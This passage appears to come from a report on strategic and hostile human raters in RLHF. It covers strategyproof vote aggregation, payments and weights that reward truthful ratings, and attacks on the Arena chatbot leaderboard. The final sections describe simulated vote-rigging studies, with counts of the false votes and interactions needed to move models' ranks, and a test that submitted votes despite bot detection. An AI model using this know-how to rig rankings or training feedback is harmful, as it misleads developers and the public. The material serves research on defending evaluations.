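Uncertainty brings back a small incentive to exaggerate. If every weight could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Detail could then be either good or bad, so the method chooses a middle level of detail. The rater at 0.1 wants more detail and can get it by reporting 0.5. All the plausible medians are then positive, and the model becomes as detailed as possible.

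For this reason the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater who misreports gains no more than

constant · κ · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

κ is small when the rater's comparisons cover all the ways possible models could differ. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that raters have good reason only to exaggerate a weight, not to reverse its sign, and that exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee on social welfare. In the example, exaggeration helps the group, whose average weight on detail is positive.

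That second guarantee limits how far the trained model's social welfare can fall below the best possible:

constant · √(d · ln(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · c · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best model. The first term accounts for the difference between a median and an average, and shrinks as raters join. The second term accounts for estimation error and grows with the number of raters. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. With 100 raters, 100 features and all unknown factors set to one, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 100 million comparisons per rater. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may need far less data in practice, but the formula doesn't give developers a realistic target.

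The part that shrinks with more raters does so only if tastes are balanced around the average, a condition the supporting lemma leaves out. Otherwise the median does not approach the average. Suppose 70% of raters have a weight of 0.1 on detail and 30% have a weight of −0.4. The average is −0.05, so brief answers maximise social welfare. But the median stays at 0.1 however many raters join, so the method chooses detailed answers. It protects against exaggeration by discarding information about how strongly people feel, as the median did for the five ideal values.

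The assumption that features vary independently is also doubtful for language models, since a more thorough answer is nearly always longer. Rewards in this setting are weighted sums of features, which can represent a rater who wants more or less detail, but not one who wants a moderate amount. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results to tasks with several steps, and leave other types of reward and restricted sets of models to future work. The results in their abstract are all theorems, which don't show how the method would perform with real raters and a language model.

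### Three other ways to combine votes

Some rules resist particular kinds of misreporting without the assumption about independent features. The table compares three of them with the standard reward model on the dry-cleaning example.

| Rule | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if 20 raters vote for C over A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score (Borda) | A | B | Rewards burying |
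| Majority label for each pair (Copeland) | A | A | Loses the size of each majority |
| Probability equal to an answer's share of first choices | A 56%, B 44% | A 56%, B 44% | Loses raters' second choices |
| Probability equal to an answer's share of all wins | A 52%, B 48% | A 45%, B 48%, C 7% | Often writes worse answers |

**Majority labels.** A developer can have several raters judge each pair and record only the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that a reward model trained on such labels follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. This fits the earlier argument about total wins, because when every label is all or nothing, an answer's total is the number of answers it beats.

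If one answer beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the rule always ranks it first. In the example, A beats B by 56 to 44 and still beats C by 80 to 20 after the 20 strategic raters bury it, so A remains first.

A larger group might gain by misreporting. Suppose 40 raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. If everyone is sincere, A wins. If the 35 who prefer B rank A last, C beats A by 60 to 40. A still beats B and B still beats C, so the votes form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. The 35 give up a certain win for A for a chance of getting B, which is worth the risk of getting C if they like A only a little more than C. Cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with just three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

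Majority labels also discard minority opinion, as reliability weights can. A 51% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote. No finite difference in scores fits a unanimous label, so the developer has to limit the scores in some other way.

Protection also depends on having enough raters for every pair. Xiao and colleagues note that in practice, usually only one rater labels each comparison, which makes standard RLHF the same as their method. But then a strategic rater decides the result for any pair they label. Even a panel of five drawn from the 100 raters in the example would choose B over A about 39% of the time.

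**Population-proportional alignment** has a model give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best, instead of always giving the single winner. Kim and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is too sensitive to small differences in support. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, raising an answer's support from 49% to 51% takes it from never appearing to always appearing, so a small group can gain a lot by shifting a close vote.

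Their method has to satisfy two conditions besides the usual ones. An answer's probability must be at least a certain fraction of the share of raters who like it best. And if a group with share w misreports, the probability of its favourite must stay below

γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

With γ₁ = 0.9, a group of 20% could raise its favourite's probability to at most 28%. The strictest version, γ₁ = 1, would limit it to 20%. Kim and colleagues stress that this prevents any group from becoming greatly over-represented but is not strategyproof, since individuals may still gain by misreporting. They prove that standard RLHF violates both conditions, however loosely one sets them. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other model beats in more than half of comparisons.

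Picking a random rater and writing that person's favourite answer would satisfy both conditions perfectly, but comparisons aren't always enough to work out how many people like each answer best. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Answer A is the favourite of half the raters in the first case and of nobody in the second. The share of raters who like each answer best is therefore not identifiable from win rates, in the sense used for the sincere share.

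Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares the win rates allow and choose probabilities close to them. An answer's share can't exceed its lowest win rate, because the raters who like it best vote for it every time. In the dry-cleaning example, these limits are 56% for A, 44% for B and zero for C, both before and after the burying. They add up to 100%, so the shares must equal the limits, and the strategic raters gain nothing. A developer who records which rater made each comparison could also count favourites directly, if each rater compares enough pairs.

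The rule protects honest minorities, such as the people who prefer brief answers about the jumper, but it protects hostile ones equally well. If 20% of raters consistently favoured an answer that recommends boiling the jumper, a perfectly proportional model would give that advice a fifth of the time. The rule also does not count second choices, so five raters with different favourites would never see the compromise they all like almost as much. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that gradually moves the result towards the Condorcet winner, and they report experiments on recommendation tasks and language models that support the method.

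Wolitzky looks for voting rules that are *fully sincere*, meaning that they satisfy two requirements in every situation. First, a voter never gains by voting for a less-preferred alternative over a more-preferred one. Second, adding a vote for an alternative helps the voter only if they prefer that alternative to the lottery that would result without the vote.

If a rule resists misreporting, responds to every vote, and depends only on how many votes each alternative gets, it must choose each alternative with probability equal to its share of the votes. The only permitted variation is to mix in a fixed lottery that ignores the votes. No deterministic rule qualifies, because it can't respond to every vote.

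The rule resists misreporting because an extra vote for one alternative lowers the chances of all the others by the same proportion, so nobody can use it to help one rival against another. Small changes to the rule destroy this property. Suppose the developer squares the vote totals before turning them into probabilities, and A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one. One more vote raises C's probability from 0.02% to 0.08%, or B's from 49% to 50%. Someone who likes C best and B almost as much therefore does better by voting for B.

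Wolitzky also shows that the result extends to voters who rank the alternatives and give points by position, as in the Borda count. In the dry-cleaning example, the model would write each answer with probability proportional to its total wins. The 20 strategic raters would then no longer gain from burying A, as they could when the answer with the highest total won. Burying lowers A's probability from 52% to 45%, but all the lost probability goes to C, which they like least, while B stays at 48%.

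This safety would lower the quality of the answers. With ten possible answers, one that every rater likes best would have a probability of only 20%, because the other nine also win comparisons against each other. Counting only first choices solves that problem, but popular compromises are then lost again.

### How much a strategic rater has to know

Misreporting can benefit a rater in theory but be too difficult in practice. Under averaging, a rater only needs to guess whether the result will fall above or below their ideal. Burying takes more knowledge, because the rater has to identify the main rival of their favourite answer and a third answer too weak to win.

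Raters who misreport can end up with a worse result if they guess wrong about what others will do. Suppose 46 raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 44 rank them B, A, C, and ten rank them C, A, B. If A's supporters all move B below C, and B's supporters all move A below C, then A gets 102 pairwise wins, B gets 88 and C gets 110, so C wins under Borda even though 90 of the 100 raters like it least.

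Paid raters seldom have the information to avoid such mistakes, so careful manipulation like that in these examples is unlikely. Simple habits, such as always choosing the shorter answer or exaggerating on a graded scale, require very little information, and a group can agree on one without knowing anything about the reward model.

A rater's influence also depends on how many raters there are. With 10,000 raters instead of five, someone whose ideal is 0.6 but who reports 1.0 would move the average by 0.00004. Among the roughly 40 contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, the same misreport would move it by 0.01. In specialist projects, a few experts may judge all the answers on a topic, so each has far more reason to misreport than a rater in a project with thousands of contractors.

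### Whether paid raters care about the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues model raters who care only about how well the trained model suits them. Few contractors fit that description, because their income depends on finishing tasks and passing checks, and they may never use the model they help train. In the ultimatum-game experiments, people who thought they were training an AI seemed to act more on intuition than calculation. Such people might not notice whether a rule is strategyproof, and might not answer differently if it were.

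Strategyproof rules should matter more when raters have a stake in the outcome, for example when political groups help decide how a chatbot discusses abortion, or when doctors from competing specialities rate medical advice. Even then, developers would have to explain the rule convincingly, because raters who wrongly believe that exaggeration works will still exaggerate.

These rules also don't stop hostile raters from reporting what they want. A rater who wants a worse model does best by voting for bad answers, and the rules count that preference like any other. A median at least limits the damage. If the rater at 0.6 turned hostile and reported 0, the median of the five ideals would fall only to the next value down, 0.3.

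A strategyproof rule also doesn't make raters read the answers. A contractor who doesn't care about the result gains nothing from lying or from being careful, and clicking at random is faster. These raters need a different incentive to work carefully, such as pay that depends on the quality of their ratings.

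## Payments and running weights that reward truthful answers

A developer needs raters to make an effort and report truthfully, but equal pay for every comparison rewards neither. In *Elicit Comparison*, a set of slides on paying for comparisons, the listed weakness of equal pay is that people "provide random information without efforts".

### Bonuses for correct answers

The most direct way to reward effort is to pay a bonus for each correct answer to a gold question. Suppose careful reading takes six minutes longer per comparison than clicking at random. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $1.50. Suppose also that one comparison in ten is a gold question, and that careful raters get 95% of them right while random clickers get 50%. Careful reading then earns a rater an average of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 extra bonuses per comparison, so each bonus must be at least about $33 to make reading worthwhile.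 At that rate, a careful rater would collect about $3.17 per comparison in bonuses, on top of any basic pay.

A single bonus for a whole batch costs about half as much. Suppose 100 comparisons contain ten gold questions and the pass mark is again eight. Nearly all careful raters pass and few coin-flippers do, so a bonus of $161 covers the extra reading time, which is worth $150. But with this bonus, a rater does best by reading about 85% of the comparisons carefully and guessing on the rest, which still gives a 90% chance of passing.

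A rater whose chatbot spots the same errors earns the same bonus in seconds, so larger bonuses also make outsourcing more profitable. If an expert's choice is treated as the correct answer on pairs like the jumper one, raters earn more by guessing the expert's taste than by reporting their own.

### Paying raters for matching one another

*Peer prediction* pays a rater according to how their answer relates to other raters' answers, so it needs no correct answers to check against. The simplest version pays $1 if a rater's vote matches another rater's vote on the same comparison. This gives raters a reason to guess what the majority will say.

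Suppose one answer in each comparison is longer. In half of the comparisons the extra length is useful, and 90% of sincere raters choose the longer answer. In the other half they split evenly. Overall, they choose the longer answer 70% of the time. A corrected score still pays $1 for a match on the same comparison, but deducts $1 if the rater's vote matches someone else's vote on a different, randomly chosen comparison. Votes on different comparisons match if both are for the longer answer or both are for the shorter one. The table shows a rater's average pay per comparison if everyone else is sincere.

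| What the rater does | Matches on the same comparison | Matches on a different comparison | Simple agreement pay | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports sincerely | 66% | 58% | 66 cents | 8 cents |
| Always votes for the longer answer | 70% | 70% | 70 cents | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 cents | 0 |
| Reads and reports the opposite | 34% | 42% | 34 cents | −8 cents |

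When raters are paid simply for agreeing with each other, someone who never reads the answers earns more than a sincere rater. A careful rater who prefers the shorter answer also gains by lying, because another rater still has a 57% chance of choosing the longer one. The corrected score removes both gains. A rater who prefers the shorter answer now loses 13 cents on average by voting "longer" (57% − 70%) and earns 13 cents by voting "shorter" (43% − 30%).

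The remaining incentive is weak, however. To cover $1.50 of reading time with an advantage of 8 cents per dollar, the developer would have to raise the reward and the deduction to $18.75 each. Careful raters would then earn an average of $150 over 100 comparisons, but about one in ten of them would lose money through bad luck.

The incentive to read disappears if each rater's tastes are fixed. If 70% of raters always prefer longer answers and 30% always prefer shorter ones, a rater's chance of a match is the same on every comparison, so the reward and the deduction cancel out on average whatever the rater does. Raters then lose nothing by answering sincerely, but they also earn nothing extra for reading.

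### Versions for linked comparisons

Comparisons of AI answers are often linked, because the same answer can appear in several. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use these links to adapt the corrected score, which they credit to Dasgupta and Ghosh. To score a vote between A and B, they look at how one rater judged a third answer, C, against B, and how another judged C against A. A vote for A earns two points if C beat B but lost to A, loses two points if C lost to B but beat A, and otherwise earns nothing. A vote for B gets the opposite score. A rater who prefers A has some evidence that A is good or B is poor, and either would make C more likely to beat B than to beat A.

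Chen, Feng and Yu prove that if everyone else is truthful, a rater earns the most by being truthful. The truthful outcome also pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, although reversing every vote pays equally well. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry model, among others, and assumes that a rater can't tell which answer others will prefer before reading them. This assumption fails if a rater can see at a glance which answer is longer and knows that most people prefer longer answers. In a test on people's sushi preferences, which don't fit the assumptions perfectly, the payments still favoured truthful reports over false ones.

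Under a similar assumption, even simply paying raters for agreement can encourage truthful answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which raters rank several answers. They gain a point for each pair that another rater put in the same order and lose one for each pair in the opposite order. If the answers look alike in advance and each rater's impression is more likely to match the true order than to reverse it, a truthful ranking gives the rater the best chance of reaching any given score. This helps when raters need a minimum score to be rehired, because a scheme in which truthful answers only maximise average pay might still reward a gamble near the threshold.

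The "true order" is a problem for preference data because raters' tastes differ. A rater who likes brief answers and knows that most people don't can expect to disagree with other raters on the jumper pair. Paying raters for agreement then gives honest raters in the minority a reason to report the majority's taste instead of their own.

All the raters could also agree on one fixed ranking and match perfectly without reading anything. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that a rule like "always put the first one on top" no longer produces matching rankings.

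Shuffling is less effective against raters who use the same chatbot. In the example with longer and shorter answers, suppose 20% of raters use a chatbot that chooses much as a sincere rater would but always makes the same choice for a given comparison, so its users always match one another. Under the corrected score, they average 15 cents per comparison without reading the answers, while careful raters average 8. Peer prediction can therefore encourage raters to outsource their judgments even when they never communicate with one another.

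### Effort and truthfulness in one model

*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) treats effort and truthfulness as two parts of a rater's strategy. It uses a principal-agent model, in which the developer pays raters for pairwise feedback but can't fully observe their work. The model's assumptions about that feedback mirror those behind reward models.

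They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have:

- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** The name suggests that answering without looking should not be a stable outcome, in which no rater gains by starting to read.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility.** In a scheme with the standard form of this property, a rater who expects others to be truthful does best by being truthful too.
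- **Effort Competitiveness.** This concerns whether the scheme makes effort pay compared with the alternatives.

A scheme can have one of these properties without the others. When raters' tastes are settled, for example, the corrected score gives them no reason to lie, but also no reason to read what they are rating. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. So far it is a research plan and offers no guarantee that a developer could rely on.

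### Charging raters for their influence

People who care about the trained model can gain more from a false report than from a bonus, so they need a different incentive. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each participant for the effect of their report on everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that payment schemes for RLHF often extend VCG.

The mechanism chooses the result with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays

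charge = others' total value if the participant had not taken part − others' total value under the chosen result

Both totals use the other participants' reports. In the averaging example, the five raters' ideal levels of detail run from 0.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. If each rater loses $100 times the squared distance between the result and their ideal, the average of the reports minimises the total loss. With the charge, the rater at 0.6 no longer gains by reporting 1.0.

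| Report from the rater at 0.6 | Resulting average | Loss from the result | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | $1.44 | $6.76 | $8.20 |

The other four raters' ideals average 0.35, so the charge rises as the result moves away from that value. This makes the fifth rater bear the others' losses as well as their own. If the rater truthfully reports 0.6, the average minimises these combined losses, so a false report can't reduce them further. A developer who employs the raters could pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the charge from it. Payments avoid the limits that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem places on rules without them, because raters have to pay for a more extreme report.

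*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to raters who give each answer a probability, such as 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, instead of choosing one. A rater's utility depends on how far the group's combined probabilities are from their own, and on what they pay. Park and colleagues show that their way of combining the reports maximises social welfare, and they design payments that make truthful reporting optimal.

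Participants can also report a whole reward model instead of separate opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style work by Sun and colleagues (2024) on fine-tuning a model with several reported reward models when participants could gain by manipulating the training. Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because each participant's charge depends on the model that the developer would have trained without them. With ten participants, an exact calculation could take 11 training runs, one with everyone and ten that each leave out one participant.

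VCG payments don't stop raters from colluding. If the raters at 0.5 and 0.6 both report 0.7, their combined losses and charges fall from $6.25 to $5.00. The rater at 0.5 ends up 35 cents worse off, but the rater at 0.6 gains $1.60 and can cover that loss.

### Weights that follow each rater's record

Payments for individual reports are complicated to bill, and most schemes of this kind deal with a single round of feedback. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose to reward raters with influence instead. In each round, perhaps once a week, every rater gives the probability that one answer in a pair is the preferred one. The system takes a weighted average of these reports and uses it for DPO. Later it observes an outcome for each pair, 1 if customers' experience favours that answer and 0 if not, and updates each rater's weight:

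new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the rater's report and the outcome, and α sets how quickly weights fall. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. Weights can only fall, but those of accurate raters fall less, so these raters gain influence relative to the others.

Squared error makes truthful reporting optimal. A rater who thinks A has a 70% chance of being preferred expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Reporting 1.0 raises the expected error to 0.30. Any report other than 0.7 also lowers the rater's expected weight in this round and every later one.

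A small change to the formula can break this property. Hedge, a common method in online learning, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × squared error), where η plays the role of α. With η = 1, the same rater maximises their expected weight by reporting about 0.8. The distortion shrinks as η gets smaller, but Hao and Duan later proved that it remains unless the rater is completely certain or considers both outcomes equally likely.

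Their guarantee concerns *regret*, the amount by which the weighted average's total error exceeds that of the best single rater in hindsight. With N raters, T rounds and a suitable α, regret is at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

Average regret per round therefore approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. It can stay above zero forever with equal weights or the median, because neither method adjusts to favour the most accurate person.

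Convergence may be slow. With five raters and weekly rounds for a year, the bound allows an average excess error of 0.37 per round. Someone who reported 0.5 every time would have an error of only 0.25. To reduce the bound to 0.05, the developer would need nearly 2,900 weekly rounds, or 56 years. Actual results can be much better, but the bound offers little assurance over the length of a normal project.

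Hao and Duan tested the method in simulations based on summaries of Reddit posts, with randomly generated preferences and outcomes. With five simulated raters over 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect each rater's accuracy. With 100 raters, average regret fell over time, while equal weighting and the median showed no such improvement. The simulations agree with the theory, but they did not include real people, who might have tried to manipulate the system.

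### How siding with the majority raises a weight

If the developer never observes outcomes, a Dawid-Skene-type algorithm can still estimate raters' reliability from how their answers agree. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (May 2026), Hao and Duan prove that raters can manipulate weights based on these estimates.

Their counterexample has two rounds. In the first, all the other raters vote for the same answer, and the remaining rater has to decide whether to join them. Suppose, for example, that there are five raters and the algorithm starts by assigning each a reliability of 0.8, weighted as if it were based on five earlier answers.

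| The fifth rater's vote | Estimated probability that the majority is right | Fifth rater's new reliability | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other four | 99.9% | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Against the other four | 98.5% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A rater who votes against the majority loses more than half of their weight, however good their reasons. A rater whose truthful votes would sometimes go against the majority therefore gains by always voting with it. Simple agreement pay has the same defect, except that the reward is money rather than influence.

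The proof shows that truthful reporting is not always optimal, but not how often a rater could profit from lying. The fifth rater has to predict how the others will vote, which is easier on one-sided comparisons than on close ones like the jumper pair. A paid rater might predict well enough by assuming the others will vote for the longer answer.

Hao and Duan offer the squared-error rule from 2024 as the truthful alternative and extend it in three ways. If the observed outcomes are wrong with probability ε, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε. For example, if 10% of the outcomes were wrong, a rater who believes A has a 70% chance would report 0.66. Another version asks only one rater per round, chosen with probability proportional to their weight, and its regret still grows with √T.

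The third extension covers newcomers who are more accurate than an established rater but start with less weight. Hao and Duan limit how long such a newcomer needs to catch up:

rounds needed ≤ ln(established weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × difference in average error)

They call this quick, but the speed depends on how much the raters differ in accuracy. If the established rater has ten times the weight, α is 0.12 and the errors differ by 0.05, the limit is 384 rounds, and it falls to 64 if the errors differ by 0.3.

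In simulations with five raters, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. With only one report per round, that rater's share was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds. Concentrating weight this way suits questions with a right answer, but on questions of taste it would let one person's preferences largely determine how the model behaves.

Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, an old, small language model, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. They used a dataset of about 500,000 WiFi transmissions and ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 for testing. The reports came from simulated users whose signal measurements differed in quality. The truthful rule did better than every alternative, including Hedge, the median and Dawid-Skene-type weights, at all the model sizes they tested.

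Their score was the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original model got wrong. It doesn't count questions that only the original model got right, so it can overstate the overall improvement. The task also has little in common with choosing the better chatbot answer, since a channel is either busy or idle.

### Outcomes, accounts and the value of money

The squared-error rule can't update any weights without later outcomes. A navigation company can check a traffic report against road sensors, but Hao and Duan acknowledge that this kind of check is unavailable in ordinary crowdsourcing. Their 2024 paper relies on customers' experience instead, but customers disagree about the jumper pair too. If the outcome is a random customer's choice and 70% of customers prefer A, every rater does best by reporting 0.7, including those who prefer B. The rule then rewards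 good forecasts of customers' preferences instead of sincere reports of the rater's own. A developer may want such forecasts, but if it has enough customer choices to check the raters, it could also train on those choices directly.

The rule also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, but a strategic rater wants to use it and could report accurately for months, then misreport on the few comparisons they care about. In the last round, raters have no future weight to lose, so the rule doesn't discourage lying.

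Raters can also escape the penalties by opening new accounts. With α = 0.12, someone who reports 0 or 1 at random has a weight of about 0.05 after 50 rounds, while an accurate rater with an average squared error of 0.09 has 0.58. If new accounts start with a weight of 1, the random rater can re-register and outweigh the accurate one. A low starting weight prevents this but also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. Gold-question bonuses have a similar weakness if a rater can abandon a failed record, as some of Scale AI's spammers did.

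Money matters to many paid raters. Hao and Duan cite research in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. But a charge prevents misreporting only if it is large enough relative to what the rater gains from changing the model. If the rater at 0.6 cares four times as much about the result as the $100 formula assumes, their best report is 0.975, close to the maximum. VCG can handle strong preferences if raters also report how strong they are, but the developer must then collect values in dollars, and wealthier participants can afford more influence. Some people also give up money when they think they are training an AI, as in the ultimatum games.

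Payments influence ordinary users even less. Someone who votes on two answers mid-conversation earns nothing for a careful vote, and the developer has no wage to dock for a false one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on incentives for raters typically assumes contracted professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting users' comparisons instead.

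## Insincere votes on public model leaderboards

Developers who pay raters can screen them, check their work and stop hiring them. The operator of a public leaderboard has little of this control, because voters are volunteers who may leave after one vote. Voters also write their own prompts, so the operator can't insert questions with known answers or hidden repeats without interrupting them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) points out that free access to AI models attracts people to these sites but gives them no explicit reason to vote carefully.

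A high rank is valuable to model developers. Zhao and colleagues cite Google's chief scientist, who used a high Arena score to present a new model as a success. Errors in the ranking can also spread to automatic benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which are justified by how well they correlate with Arena's votes.

Betting also gives outsiders a motive to vote insincerely. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists $447,000 of trades by 531 traders on a market that depended on the top Arena score at the end of 2025. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* warns that such a market can exist without the platform's agreement or knowledge. Someone who promotes a model to win a bet is a hostile rater, even if the model is good. A fan who always votes for the same company because they want its style of answer to prevail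 is closer to a strategic rater.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena, formerly called LMArena, is the largest test case. According to Sacra's outside analysis, *Arena owns model feedback loop*, it had 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 82 million votes by June 2026. Zhao and colleagues counted 2 million votes in October 2024. The newer total may include votes on images and video, so the ranking of text models probably depends on far fewer votes.

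LMArena has told its users that their votes influence which model variants companies release and have already changed how companies train models. It also sells evaluations to AI companies.

A large number of votes across the leaderboard does little to protect a new model's score. Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. If a model has won 500 of 1,000 comparisons against equally strong rivals, adding 50 false votes in its favor raises its score by about 17 points. Moving a model with 50,000 votes by the same amount would take 2,500 false votes. Companies face the same problem when they choose between unreleased variants using 1,000 votes per variant.

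Arena's April 2026 policy sets detailed conditions for companies that submit models but has no rules on fraudulent voting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several measures that limit insincere votes.

| Date | Change | Effect on insincere votes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Arena starts removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns | Targets people who vote arbitrarily |
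| January 2026 | It applies its vote filters more consistently and removes duplicate votes from the text-to-image and video rankings | Makes repeated votes less useful |
| March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a video prompt can vote on the results | Stops a crowd from voting on one comparison |
| May 2026 | It starts counting votes from ordinary chats that the site has turned into comparisons, and corrects two biases in them | Removes an advantage for the left-hand answer |

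The September 2025 entry doesn't specify the statistical test or the number of votes the filter removed, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

The left-hand bias in the last row may reflect careless voting. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons of two random models. Users who want to get back to their conversation might click on the first answer without reading the second. Sincere readers can also favour whichever answer they read first, so the bias can't be used to work out how many voters were careless. Arena's correction removes the average advantage of the left-hand position but can't recover the preferences that careless voters didn't report.

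Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, but in 2024 Zhao and colleagues listed a daily limit on votes from each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Arena's home page offers free accounts but does not state whether voting requires one.

### Random votes in a crowded ranking

Zhao and colleagues used 55,000 published Arena votes covering 64 models to test how careless voting affects the ranking. They treated the recorded votes as true preferences, replaced a share of them with random ones and recalculated the ranking. They tracked three models, all old and small by current standards.

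| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models moved by five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13B fell at 5% before rising at 10%, which also suggests that chance determined much of the result. On average, random votes only shrink the differences between models, as annotators who choose at random do in training data. With 10% random votes, a 70% win rate would fall to 68%, and the corresponding lead would fall from 147 points to 131.

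That shrinkage is small compared with the uncertainty in a dataset of this size. An average model appears in about 1,700 of the 55,000 comparisons, which gives its win rate a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 17 Arena points. Where models have similar scores, 17 points can span several ranks. The experiment therefore shows that middle ranks are unstable when votes are few, but not that 10% careless voting would move models by five places on today's much larger site. Zhao and colleagues also stress that they cannot estimate the actual share of careless voters.

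Added votes distort rankings more when they consistently promote one model than when they are random. At 10%, such votes were enough to raise Llama-2-7B from 21st to 17th, Mistral from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th.

### How many false votes an attacker needs

Two other teams estimated how hard deliberate manipulation would be, using a much larger set of about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Both ran their attacks only in simulations, after warning the platform in August and September 2024.

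Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They distinguish votes from interactions, which include every prompt an attacker submits, even when the model the attacker wants to promote or demote doesn't appear. If 129 models are sampled evenly, each appears in about one comparison in 65.

| Simulated change in rank | Votes the model already had | False votes | Interactions |
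|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the abstract, an attack takes roughly a thousand votes, which is a fair summary for a move of one or two places near the top. But casting those votes takes tens of thousands of interactions, and a platform that monitors interactions could notice the attacker during any of them. These estimates assume that nearly all models appear equally often, while Arena shows new and leading models more often. If the target appeared in one comparison in ten, the 696 votes for Gemini would take about 7,000 interactions instead of 45,000.

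Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker trying to promote one model can also change its rank by voting on comparisons between other models, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all scores together. In their main simulations, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker used every comparison, and by about four when the attacker used only comparisons that included that model. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gains by at most one place.

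Min and colleagues count every interaction as a vote, so their 20,000 corresponds to the interactions in the table, not to the false votes. They write in their abstract of "only hundreds of new votes", but their main simulations averaged about 2,000 per place gained. A few hundred could still be enough where two models are nearly tied. Many of the results concern a model that started around 92nd, so they are less informative about the contest for first place.

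A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes in English. The attacker gained about five places on average with access to the full voting history, but only about three with just the public scores. Any attack would be harder on the full site, which has more existing votes.

Neither study measures how much effort an attack would take now. Arena has since added filters and collected many more votes, which should make an attack harder. But it has also added models, and if their quality is similar, their scores will be closer together, which could make their ranks easier to change.

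### Reported attempts

In a note published with the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the platform said in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because the platform would not know about attacks it had failed to detect.

In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the real Arena site and managed to submit votes despite two bot-detection services. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. The test did not show that 1,000 automated votes for one model would have passed Arena's later checks or counted in the published scores.

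An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes and made thousands of dollars on betting markets. Arena responded by describing its defences, and no one has independently confirmed that the votes counted. Arena's September 2025 filter suggests that it found users with suspicious records, but the changelog describes their votes as arbitrary, which fits carelessness better than a coordinated attack.

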